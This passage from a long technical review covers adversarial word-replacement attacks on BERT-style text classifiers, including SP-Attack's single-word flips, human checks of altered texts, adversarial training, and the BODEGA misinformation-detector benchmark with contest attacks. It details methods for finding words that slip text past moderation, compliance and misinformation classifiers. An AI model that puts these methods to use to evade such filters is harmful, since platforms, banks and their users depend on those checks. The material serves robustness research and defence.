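| MNLI, matched | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 9.6% (78) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 8.3% (86) |

On MNLI, most of the advantage over TextFooler existed before any training, so reinforcement learning can explain only part of it. The query counts also exclude training queries. That matters little for a tester with a local copy of the classifier, but an outsider would have to send those queries to the live service or train on a substitute.

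The final version set $\alpha$ to 1, so the attacker got no reward for preserving meaning. This version had no grammar rule, and the paper reports no human check of the altered texts. In one example, the attacker replaced a full stop with the letter "g", which turned "people" into "peopleg" and changed the classifier's answer. Readers would still understand that sentence, so the classifier made a mistake. It is unknown how often the other changes left the correct answer the same. The paper also tests the attacker on chat models, where it succeeded much less consistently.

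### What stricter rules did to TextFooler

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether TextFooler and an older search, GeneticAttack, preserved meaning as their inventors claimed. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of search and dataset and collected ten judgments on each from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

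The wording of the question may partly explain why this result looks worse than the one Jin's team reported. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so asking directly whether the meaning survived is a stricter test. The workers were also right 69% of the time about which film-review sentences a computer had altered, compared with 50% for guessing. For 50% of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

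*Elephant in the Room* (2020), a comparison of several attacks, had assessed TextFooler more favorably, rating it generally the best across all its criteria, including how well it preserved content. The two findings are compatible, because a method can be better than its competitors and still change the meaning too often.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its filters. They asked people whether pairs of words and pairs of passages had the same meaning, and set the thresholds where the average answer was that they did. This raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9. For whole passages they required 0.98, measured with a different sentence encoder and so not comparable with USE scores. They also rejected any change that introduced an error the grammar checker could detect. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4. The table shows the attack success rates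 against BERT, including runs with one of the new rules removed.

| Filters | Film-review sentences (%) | Full film reviews (%) | Yelp reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 86.6 | 85.0 | 93.2 |
| All the stricter rules | 10.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Stricter, without the grammar rule | 11.6 | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| Stricter, without the sentence rule | 28.7 | 45.0 | 22.9 |
| Stricter, without the word rule | 52.9 | 87.1 | 74.6 |

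The word threshold had the largest effect, and the grammar checker had hardly any. At a success rate of 10.6%, a classifier with 86% clean accuracy still labels about 77% of the texts correctly after the search, compared with 11.5% under the old filters. Depending on which figure they saw, readers could conclude that BERT was fairly robust or nearly useless against an opponent.

Differences in filters can also reverse a comparison between searches. Jin's team reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but that lead came from TextFooler's looser filters. When Morris's team gave both searches the same filters, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, although it needed far more queries (about 4,400 per sentence against 27 under the strict rules).

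### How people read the altered texts

The 378-person survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues is the largest human study in this group. It compared nine word-replacement methods on reviews of at most 50 words. All the altered reviews had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant read five altered and five original reviews without knowing which were which. For each review, they labelled the sentiment and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it.

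| Texts | Given the original label (%) | Judged computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8 | 21.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| All nine methods | 71.9 | 60.3 |

People disagreed with the original label on 28% of the altered reviews, but also on 11% of the unaltered ones, so the changes account for about 17 percentage points. For BAE and CLARE, the difference is about 33 points. With only two labels to choose from, 55% agreement with the original labels is barely better than guessing.

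TextFooler's texts kept their original labels well, even though Morris's workers gave them low marks for preserving meaning. This is possible because a replacement can change what a review says without changing whether the reviewer liked the film. BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than TextFooler's but lost the original label far more often, as one would expect if BERT sometimes replaced "good" with "bad".

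BAE's results here are also much worse than the 84% to 85% from its inventors' own test. The two studies attacked different classifiers and used different texts. The survey also sampled evenly across small and large changes, up to 40% of the words, so its percentages don't describe a typical run of each method. But the number of changed words did not affect whether people kept the original label, so limiting replacements would not have solved the problem.

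Automatic checks were a poor substitute for the participants' judgments. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants said that 40.6% contained errors that were not in the originals.

### When the classifier is right

Several of TextFooler's published successes probably changed which label was correct. Morris's team printed ten randomly chosen attempts on film-review sentences, nine of which TextFooler had counted as successes. In one, "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" became "a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots", and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", with the same result. A person might well label the new versions negative too.

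When a word replacement changes a sentence's meaning and the classifier correctly changes its answer, the error lies in the similarity filter that accepted the replacement. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from natural language inference. The first sentence says that two bearded men sit side by side, and the second says that two men are sitting down. The classifier correctly answers that the second follows from the first. The search then changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly answers that it contradicts the first. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gives the two versions of the second sentence a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary test would record the changed answer as a classifier error.

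A word replacement that changes the meaning is more likely to pass a similarity check in a long text, because one changed word has less effect on the vector for the whole text. A fixed threshold that rules out replacing "good" with "bad" in a short sentence may allow it in a long review.

Morris also ran two searches, one that used synonyms to fool classifiers and one that replaced at least three words with their opposites to fool the similarity filter. At any given threshold, the first search succeeded more than twice as often as the second. This suggests that most reported successes may be real errors by the classifier. But because the searches were different, the comparison doesn't show what share of TextFooler's successes were real.

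Human labels can correct a reported success rate. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and a search flips its label on 80 of those 90, an attack success rate of 89%. If people judge that the original label still fits only 44 of the 80 altered reviews, the success rate falls to 49% and the upper bound on robust accuracy rises from 10% to 46%. Robust accuracy may still be lower than 46%, because the search stopped at the first flip it found in each of the other 36 reviews and might have found a valid one if it had continued. A better test applies the stricter filter during the search, as Morris's team did, and then has people check the results.

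A strict filter can also hide real errors. In another of the ten sentences, TextFooler replaced "passable" with "presentable" in "this could be a passable date film", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. Most readers would probably label both versions the same way, but under the stricter rules the search found no successful replacement for this sentence. The 10.6% success rate may be too low, just as 86.6% was probably too high. Morris's team accept that their thresholds won't suit every situation. A tester who reports a success rate should also report the thresholds and the share of altered texts to which people gave the original label.

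### Training on disputed examples

The usual repair is adversarial training, which raised accuracy in the first reports but still left classifiers wrong on most attacked texts. Jin's team added TextFooler's examples to the training data, which raised BERT's accuracy under a new search from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences. Li's team raised accuracy under their own search from 7.9% to 23.1% on matched MNLI pairs.

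Morris and colleagues could not reproduce the gain in robustness that Jin's team reported for film reviews. They trained one group of BERT classifiers with 7,382 examples from TextFooler and another with 825 from the stricter version, and repeated each experiment five times from different random starting points. Neither group was significantly more robust than classifiers trained on the original reviews alone. Because the results varied so much between runs, Morris and colleagues suspected that Jin's team had trained a single classifier and happened to get a robust one.

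Word replacements that change a text's meaning also cause problems for this kind of training, because the added examples keep the original text's label. If the search replaces "powerful" with "pompous" in a positive review, the classifier learns to treat "pompous" as praise. In the same experiments, training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on the smaller, stricter set raised it slightly.

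## Single-word changes as a measure and as training data

The searches in the previous section can replace any number of words, but many of their successful examples change only one. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) used this observation to develop a measure of robustness, a search and a way of retraining classifiers. Most of the team worked at MIT, and *Expert Systems* published the paper in July 2025.

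The researchers wanted to check the classifiers that companies use to screen chatbot replies. MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot answers routine questions about balances and credit cards. The bank could be liable if a reply amounted to financial advice, so a text classifier checks each reply before the customer sees it. Usually nobody is trying to fool this classifier, because the bank's own chatbot writes the replies. But a busy chatbot writes so many replies that some will, by chance, contain a word that causes the classifier to mislabel them.

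Xu and colleagues used public collections of news stories, film reviews and hate speech, and did not test a financial-advice classifier. Most of their results are for classifiers built on BERT and DistilBERT.

### How often one word is enough

Xu and colleagues first ran three existing searches against BERT and counted the successes that had changed a single word.

| Search | Success rate on news (%) | One-word share of successes (%) | Success rate on film reviews (%) | One-word share of successes (%) |
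|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 17.0 | 72.4 | 49.2 |
| BAE | 19.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 66.6 |
| CLARE | 84.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 66.2 |

Kalyan Veeramachaneni, one of the researchers, told MIT that "most of the time, this was just a one-word change". The table supports this claim for BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but not for TextFooler or for any of the searches on news.

The same words also recurred in successful attacks. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made the classifier label business stories as technology stories. An attacker who knows such a word can try it first and use far fewer queries, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer could reuse a list of harmless words.

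### Two measures, κ and ρ

Let $D^+$ be the set of sentences that the classifier labels correctly, and let $V$ be the classifier's vocabulary. A word $w \in V$ can flip a sentence if replacing some single word in the sentence with $w$ makes the classifier label it incorrectly. The single-word flip capability of $w$, $\kappa(w)$, is the share of sentences in $D^+$ that $w$ can flip.

The robustness of the whole classifier, $\rho$, is the share of sentence-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the sentence at any position. To see how the two are related, let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if word $j$ flips sentence $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

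$$\kappa(w_j) = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_i F_{ij}$$

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D^+|\,|V|}\sum_{i,j}(1-F_{ij}) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j \kappa(w_j)$$

So $\rho$ is 1 minus the average $\kappa$. An invented example with four business stories and a five-word vocabulary shows how this works.

| | Linux | online | coach | bank | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | flips | flips | flips | – | – |
| Story 2 | flips | flips | – | – | – |
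| Story 3 | flips | – | – | – | – |
| Story 4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The average $\kappa$ is 1.5 divided by 5, or 0.30, so $\rho$ should be 0.70. Counting the pairs directly gives the same answer, because 14 of the 20 do not flip.

An attacker who could use any of these words would succeed on three of the four stories, an attack success rate of 75%. If retraining stops "online" and "coach" from flipping any story, $\rho$ rises from 70% to 85%, but the attack success rate stays at 75% because "Linux" still flips the same three stories.

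Xu and colleagues argue that $\rho$ is more informative than the attack success rate, which counts a sentence the same whether one single-word change or thousands of different ones would flip its label. $\rho$ reflects this difference, so it is useful for tracking gradual progress. But it is an average over words, and an attacker doesn't choose words at random, so a classifier can have a high $\rho$ and still have a high attack success rate.

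$\rho$ also does not measure how often the bank's classifier will fail by accident. It gives "Linux" the same weight as "account", although a bank's chatbot will write "account" far more often.

### Estimating the effect of a word from the gradient

Calculating $\rho$ exactly requires checking every one-word variant of each text. Xu and colleagues left out punctuation and word fragments, which left a vocabulary of about 20,000 words. The news texts averaged 43 words, so a typical one has some 860,000 variants. On one graphics processor, checking every variant took about 12 minutes for each news text (197 hours in total) and 7 minutes for each film review (115 hours in total).

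To avoid most of these checks, the team adapted an idea from HotFlip, the gradient-based search that Huang and colleagues compared with a full check. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, designed it for classifiers that read text one character at a time. Each character is a one-hot vector, so replacing the letter $a$ with $b$ subtracts 1 at the position for $a$ and adds 1 at the position for $b$. If $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse, the estimated effect of the replacement is

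$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

The gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the classifier can be used to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position. Testing the replacements directly would take a separate run for each one. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday changed the classifier's prediction from world news, with a score of 57%, to science and technology, with a score of 95%.

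Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole words. They hide the word at position $k$ behind a mask, the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its original training. They then run the classifier on this masked sentence $s_k$, and compute the gradient $g_k$ of the log probability of the correct label with respect to the mask's vector. The estimated log probability after putting word $w$ in that position is

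$$u_w^{(k)} = \log f(y \mid s_k) + g_k \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}})$$

where $e_w$ and $e_{\text{mask}}$ are the vectors for the word and the mask. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 on the masked sentence, so the log probability is −0.22. Suppose also that the word vectors have only two entries and the gradient is (−2, 1). For a word whose vector differs from the mask's by (0.5, −0.3), the inner product is −1.0 − 0.3 = −1.3. The estimated log probability is then −1.52, or a probability of about 0.22, so this word will probably change the predicted label. For a word that differs by (0.1, 0.2), the inner product is zero and the estimated probability stays at 0.80.

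Each estimate takes one short calculation, and the gradient is the same for all 20,000 words at a given position. But the estimate assumes that the classifier's output changes linearly, which is only roughly true, so the search still has to confirm each promising replacement by running the classifier.

### Why stopping early gives an upper bound

For each sentence, the search sorts the replacements by estimated probability and tries the lowest first. It stops this stage after a fixed number of failures in a row, normally 512. It then tries words that have already changed the classification of many other sentences in the same category, putting each word where the estimate is lowest, and stops after the same number of failures.

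The search counts a flip only when the classifier's prediction changes, but it can miss flips among the replacements it skips. An incomplete search therefore gives an upper bound on $\rho$, as it does for robust accuracy, and lower bounds on $\kappa$.

| Texts | Exact ρ (%) | Estimated ρ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| Film reviews | 83.8 | 86.4 |

These gaps are larger when measured as a share of the flips. On film reviews, 16.2% of sentence-word pairs flip and the search found 13.6%, so it missed about one flip in six. On news, it missed about one in fifteen. A tester comparing two classifiers whose estimates differ by only one or two percentage points should therefore let the search run longer before drawing a conclusion.

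### The most powerful words

The exact calculation showed that 95% of words could each flip the classifier's prediction on at least 6.5% of the news examples and at least 12.4% of the film reviews. The top 0.1% of words, about 20 of them, could flip as many as 38.7% of the news examples and 49.4% of the film reviews.

These figures describe single words, not the top 20 combined. "Linux" alone could flip 49% of the news examples, so 38.7% is probably the minimum for a word to be in the top 0.1%.

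One well-chosen word can flip almost half the film reviews. MIT's article instead states that 0.1% of the words could account for almost half of all flips, which can't be right for these two classifiers. The average word flips 16.2% of the reviews, so even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every review, they would account for only about 0.6% of all flips.

In news classification, seven of the ten most powerful words concerned technology. Xu and colleagues point out that changing one word of a sports or business story to "Linux" does not make it a technology story. They conclude that the classifier had probably learned a superficial association between such words and the technology label. Deleting the words from stories that already contained them hardly affected accuracy, so the classifier didn't need them to recognise those stories.

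The film-review results are harder to interpret because most of the ten most powerful words were negative, such as "never". Putting "never" into a favourable review can make it unfavourable, and then the classifier should change its answer. The definitions of $\kappa$ and $\rho$ do not depend on meaning or grammar, so these changes still count as failures, and even a perfect sentiment classifier would have a $\rho$ below 100%.

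### SP-Attack

SP-Attack, the team's search method, has to turn these raw flips into sentences a reader would accept. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated $\kappa$ and considers each one at every position in the sentence. A 32-word film review therefore has 1,600 candidates. SP-Attack tries them in random order until it finds 50 that flip the answer or runs out.

SP-Attack then scores each of these candidates by its similarity to the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, and by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the wording is under a language model. It outputs the candidate with the best combined score. Xu and colleagues count that candidate as a success only if its similarity score is above 0.8.

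SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of the news stories and 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. Across four datasets and two classifiers, its success rate was at least 73%. In four of the eight combinations, it beat the best of the three older searches, even though those could change several words.

The team also paid online workers to judge 100 news texts and 100 film reviews that TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all attacked successfully. The workers agreed that SP-Attack's versions kept the original label in 87% of the news judgments and 93% of the film-review judgments, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler's. If the 87% held for all of SP-Attack's successes on news, counting only those that kept the label would lower its success rate there from 82.7% to about 72%. The sample may not be typical, though, because it left out texts that only SP-Attack could flip.

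Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip's search to a word-based sentiment classifier, allowing a replacement only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and close to it in meaning. With one or two replacements, they fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly. By contrast, SP-Attack succeeded 82.1% of the time against BERT on a version of the same sentiment collection.

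Part of the difference may come from the classifiers, but the rules also differ greatly. SP-Attack compares only whole sentences, so it can replace a word with an unrelated one if the rest of the sentence stays the same. When Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler, the limit on word similarity lowered success rates more than any other rule. SP-Attack's high success rates therefore mean that BERT often misclassifies a sentence when one word is replaced with an unexpected one, not that it often fails when the replacement is a synonym.

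SP-Attack needs fewer queries overall than CLARE only if the attacker uses it on many texts. On film reviews, it needed about 470 queries for each text it attacked, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. But estimating $\kappa$ beforehand took 12,242 queries for each sentence in the sample. A sample of 1,000 sentences would take about 12 million queries, and the attacker would have to attack more than 12,000 texts before SP-Attack used fewer queries in total. The extra queries matter little to a bank testing its own classifier on its own computers.

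### Training on the altered sentences

Once a search has found adversarial examples, a developer can train on them. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, write the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, x'_\theta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, $L$ is the loss, and $x'_\theta$ is the adversarial example that a search finds for $x$. Training lowers the loss on both the original and the altered text, and $\alpha$ sets how much the altered text counts. Both terms use the original label $y$, so the method assumes that $y$ is still correct for the altered text.

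The altered text depends on $\theta$ because the search runs against the current classifier. After some training, the old examples no longer fool the classifier, so the search has to find new ones. In Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, the classifier first trains once on the ordinary training data. Then, three times over, the search produces new adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training data, and the classifier trains on these and the original data.

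The main obstacle is the time it takes to search for word changes. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews with TextFooler took nearly five hours. A2T reduced this to about 100 minutes by ranking words with the gradient and using a smaller model to check similarity. Training on more adversarial examples did not necessarily help, and a 20% share gave a more robust classifier than larger shares.

Ordinary data augmentation takes less computation because it alters training texts without checking what fools the classifier. A developer might replace random words, or translate a text into German and back. In the HotFlip experiments, the search fooled an ordinary character-based classifier on 98.2% of news stories. Adding training examples with randomly changed characters lowered this to 95.6%. Adding HotFlip's own examples lowered it to 69.3%, and also reduced errors on unaltered stories from 8.3% to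 7.7%.

Xu and colleagues' method, SP-Defense, combines the two approaches. For half of each training batch, it uses the gradient to choose the single-word replacement that should do the most damage. This takes only one forward and one backward pass per sentence, because the method doesn't hide each word in turn. It divides the other half at random between unaltered texts, texts with one random replacement, and texts containing a word much more common in a different category. Training took 1.1 to 1.4 hours, compared with 3.5 to 15 hours for A2T.

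The table gives SP-Attack's success rate, in per cent, before and after each kind of training. "Short reviews" is a second collection of film-review sentences.

| Classifier and texts | No extra training | Random replacements | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 82.7 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 33.7 |
| BERT, film reviews | 93.5 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| BERT, short reviews | 82.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
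| BERT, hate speech | 92.1 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 64.4 |
| DistilBERT, news | 89.9 | 69.5 | 64.8 | 43.1 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 73.2 | 92.2 | 88.8 | 73.4 |
| DistilBERT, short reviews | 85.1 | 87.2 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 94.2 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 68.4 |

SP-Defense worked best for BERT on news, where it cut the attack success rate by more than half and clean accuracy rose from 93.7% to 94.3%. In most other cases, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

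Other results are less encouraging. SP-Defense made no difference to DistilBERT on film reviews, although the other two methods made it considerably worse. The BERT hate speech classifier improved, but one changed word still defeated it on 64.4% of the texts it had labelled correctly. MIT's article puts the smallest improvement at about 2%, which leaves out the film-review case. The paper's appendix contains another exception, involving RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more thorough pretraining. Its failure rate fell from 78.7% to 14.9% on news but rose slightly on short reviews, from 68.1% to 70.8%.

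The DistilBERT result also shows how far $\rho$ and the attack success rate can diverge. SP-Defense raised $\rho$ from 85.6% to 99.8% on film reviews from the training data, but only from 72.7% to 79.6% on test reviews, where the attack success rate did not improve. Much of the robustness to single-word changes that the classifier gained on its training texts did not carry over to new ones. A bank that used this measure would need to calculate it on replies not used in training.

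### Why gains on one search may not carry over

In the table above, the search used for testing closely resembled the one SP-Defense used for training. The training reduced the effectiveness of older searches much less. The figures below are percentages for BERT on news.

| Search used for testing | Success before SP-Defense | Success after SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| SP-Attack | 82.7 | 33.7 |
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 60.9 |
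| BAE | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| CLARE | 84.4 | 81.4 |

The retrained classifier is much harder to fool with SP-Attack but hardly any harder to fool with CLARE. Xu and colleagues found that CLARE's one-word successes fell from 32.6% to 19.0% after retraining, but CLARE made up for most of the loss by changing more words.

Yoo and Qi found a similar pattern with A2T. Training BERT with A2T on sentence pairs from SNLI cut the success rate of A2T's own search from 53.3% to 15.6%, but TextFooler's fell only from 97.5% to 92.2%. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler became slightly more successful. Training helped more against TextFooler on long film reviews, where its success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0%. Overall, the success rates of four searches not used in training fell in 59 of 64 comparisons, though many of the reductions were tiny.

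One of their tests helps explain the pattern. They collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary classifier on long film reviews and gave them to the classifier trained with A2T, which labelled 94% of them correctly. But a new TextFooler search against the A2T-trained classifier still succeeded 66.0% of the time. A developer who retests a classifier only on saved examples will therefore overestimate how much the training improved its robustness.

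A search used in training is also often weaker than one an opponent can run, because it has to be fast enough to produce examples for thousands of texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues made all their training changes at once after a single backward pass, but tested with a slower search that recalculated the gradient after each change and compared several sequences of changes. They gave this difference as the main reason the slower search still succeeded on 69.3% of stories after training, a rate they considered unacceptable.

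The choice of replacement words also matters. Yoo and Qi tried a version of A2T in which BERT supplied the replacements, as it does in BAE. Training with it lowered clean accuracy on SNLI from 90.3% to 87.9%, while training with the synonym version left accuracy almost unchanged. They attribute the drop to BERT replacements that changed the sentence's meaning.

Replacements that change the correct answer can also distort the test. RoBERTa was generally more accurate than BERT but seemed more vulnerable to the search that used BERT to suggest replacement words. Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa more often changed its prediction to match the new correct answer, and that the test counted these correct predictions as failures.

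SP-Defense may also train on wrong labels, because it chooses the most damaging word without checking whether that word changes the meaning. Clean accuracy may not reveal the problem, since most reviews contain many other clues to the label. A tester could look for it with pairs of sentences that have opposite labels and differ only in a word such as "never".

### Using the measures on a deployed classifier

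A bank applying this work would have to calculate $\kappa$ for its own classifier, because the powerful words differ from task to task. It would also need to separate two kinds of error that the published $\kappa$ combines. A word that makes the classifier approve a reply containing financial advice exposes the bank to liability, while a word that makes it block a harmless reply only annoys a customer. The bank could separate them by calculating $\kappa$ once for replies that contain advice and once for replies that don't.

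Calculating $\kappa$ this way requires the classifier's gradients, so a company that rents a classifier and sees only its labels would need far more queries to find the powerful words. Xu and colleagues' software is free to download, which makes the calculation easier for those with access to the gradients.

The paper covers only small language models and leaves larger ones to future work. *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, Xu's 2023 doctoral thesis, introduced the single-word method and found that prompt-based classifiers, which ask a language model for the label, were also vulnerable to attack. That result doesn't show whether changing one word would flip a current large model's label as often as it flips BERT's.

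People also have to check that the original labels are still correct for the altered sentences, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A bank would have to ask compliance staff to read a sample of the altered replies, since one word may determine whether a reply counts as information or financial advice.

The list of powerful words needs protection too. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who calculates $\kappa$ and passes the top words to outsiders, who could then try them in each new text with few queries and no gradients. Retraining would weaken some of those words, but the bank would have to calculate $\kappa$ again to find out which still worked.

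## Misinformation detectors and the effect of model size

People who spread false or slanted stories benefit directly when a misinformation detector fails, so they have a reason to attack it. Large platforms use these text classifiers to remove posts automatically or flag them for human moderators. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for testing such classifiers with adversarial examples. A later version of the paper reported the surprising result that classifiers built on large language models were often easier to fool than one built on the smaller BERT.

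### Tasks, classifiers and searches

BODEGA covers four tasks, each with two possible labels.

| Task | What the classifier reads | What counts as non-credible | Training texts | Texts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | A whole news article | The article comes from an outlet that journalists judged strongly biased | 60,235 | 400 |
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | The sentence uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving | 12,675 | 416 |
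| Fact checking | A claim and evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 405 |
| Rumours | A Twitter post and its replies | The first post spreads a rumour | 8,694 | 415 |

These labels don't always match whether a text is true. An accurate article from a partisan outlet counts as non-credible, and some rumours later turn out to be true. The fact-checking classifier only predicts whether the supplied evidence supports the claim.

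Przybyła and colleagues trained four classifiers for each task. The smallest was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions, with about one million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The others were BERT and two versions of Google's open language model Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. On unaltered texts, the F1 score for fact checking was 0.75 for the BiLSTM, 0.94 for BERT and 0.97 for both Gemma models. For partisan news, the scores ranged only from 0.71 to 0.78.

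The team attacked these classifiers with eight existing searches, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and DeepWordBug. The attacker sees the classifier's scores, knows its general design and has its training data, but can't see its internals. BODEGA sets no query limit, because real limits differ between services, but it records how many queries each search uses.

Each search runs in two ways. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier's answer changes at all, even from wrong to right. A targeted attack is closer to what a propagandist wants. It starts with a non-credible text that the classifier caught, and succeeds only if the classifier labels the altered version credible.

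### A score with three factors

BODEGA gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's answer changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to score how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is $1 - d/n$, where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and $n$ is the length of the longer text.

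In one of the paper's examples, the attacker replaces "approaching" with "coming" in the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" The headline has 67 characters and the replacement takes seven edits, so character similarity is $1 - 7/67$, or about 0.90. If BLEURT gives the pair 0.80 and the classifier changes its answer, the score is $1 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$. If the classifier still blocks the headline, the score is 0. The result for a search is the average score over all the attacked texts.

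Because the score is a product, very different attacks can get nearly the same score. On partisan news, BAE scored 0.36 and PWWS, a search that takes synonyms from a dictionary, scored 0.37. But BAE changed the classifier's answer on 60% of the articles, while PWWS changed it on 79%, with wording less similar to the original. A platform that wants to know how much propaganda would get through needs these percentages.

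A detector can fail completely even when the attack's score is low. In the targeted attack on rumours, BERT-Attack fooled the larger Gemma model on every thread the model had originally caught, yet the attack scored only 0.44. The score was low because BLEURT gave the altered threads an average similarity of 0.46, although 96% of the characters were unchanged. Przybyła's team warn that BLEURT may be unreliable on the irregular language of tweets.

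A text can also score highly when its correct label has changed. One of BERT-Attack's highest-scoring examples changed the year in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to 1987, while the evidence still gave 1986. A fact-checking classifier should change its answer here. The researchers read the 20 highest-scoring examples for each task from BERT-Attack's runs against the BiLSTM. They found large changes of meaning in eight of the rumour examples, five of the fact-checking examples, one of the news examples and none of the propaganda examples.

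### Results by task, and the role of length

The table shows the best search for each task in the untargeted attacks, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Task | Best search | BODEGA score | Answers changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | BERT-Attack | 0.56 | 90 | 910 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 0.49 | 84 | 887 |
| Fact checking | BERT-Attack | 0.57 | 83 | 153 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 0.25 | 62 | 860 |

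Long texts take more queries, partly because BERT-Attack masks each word in turn to find the important ones. On short texts, attacks that used more queries often scored only slightly higher. On propaganda, BERT-Attack scored 0.46 with 76 queries, while Genetic, which creates new versions of a text from the most promising earlier ones, needed 887 queries to reach 0.49.

Text length had no consistent effect on how easily the classifiers were fooled. A partisan article repeats its message, so an attacker can change a minor detail without changing the overall meaning. In an article of about 450 words on the fighting in Aleppo, replacing "east" with "south" in one sentence changed the BiLSTM's answer. Rumour threads are also long, but they were the hardest to attack. Przybyła's team suggest that each reply gives the classifier another clue, so the attacker has to change many replies.

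### CheckThat! 2024 and a retrained classifier

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used the BODEGA score, run by CheckThat!, an evaluation lab for misinformation research. Teams had to produce adversarial examples for the four BODEGA tasks and a fifth with 595 claims about COVID-19 and accompanying evidence. The organisers gave the teams a BiLSTM and a BERT classifier from the start, but withheld a RoBERTa classifier until the test phase. The RoBERTa classifier had already undergone adversarial training, so the contest also tested whether that training protected it against new attacks.

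OpenFact, the top-performing entry, extended BERT-Attack's search. The team increased the number of candidate words from 36 to 72 and accepted less likely ones. On propaganda, these two changes raised the success rate against RoBERTa from 39% to 46%, and the average number of queries from 120 to 201. The team also ranked words by how much their best replacement changed the score, replaced several words at once, and ran other searches on the texts for which the attack still failed.

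*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter et al., 2025) describes BeamAttack, which developed from another entry. At each step, BeamAttack keeps the $k$ most promising versions of the text. Searches such as TextFooler keep only one, so an early bad choice can spoil the rest of the search. With $k = 2$ and six changes tried on each version, BeamAttack tests 12 versions at every step and keeps the best two. It can replace a word with a suggestion from a language model, delete it or leave it alone. Once it has found enough successful versions, it returns the one closest to the original by BLEURT score.

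The table shows the percentage of texts on which each search changed the classifier's answer.

| Task | BERT-Attack on ordinary BERT | BERT-Attack on retrained RoBERTa | OpenFact on retrained RoBERTa | BeamAttack on retrained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 96 | 67 | 99 | 100 |
| Propaganda | 70 | 32 | 93 | 97 |
| Fact checking | 77 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Rumours | 44 | 41 | 71 | 87 |
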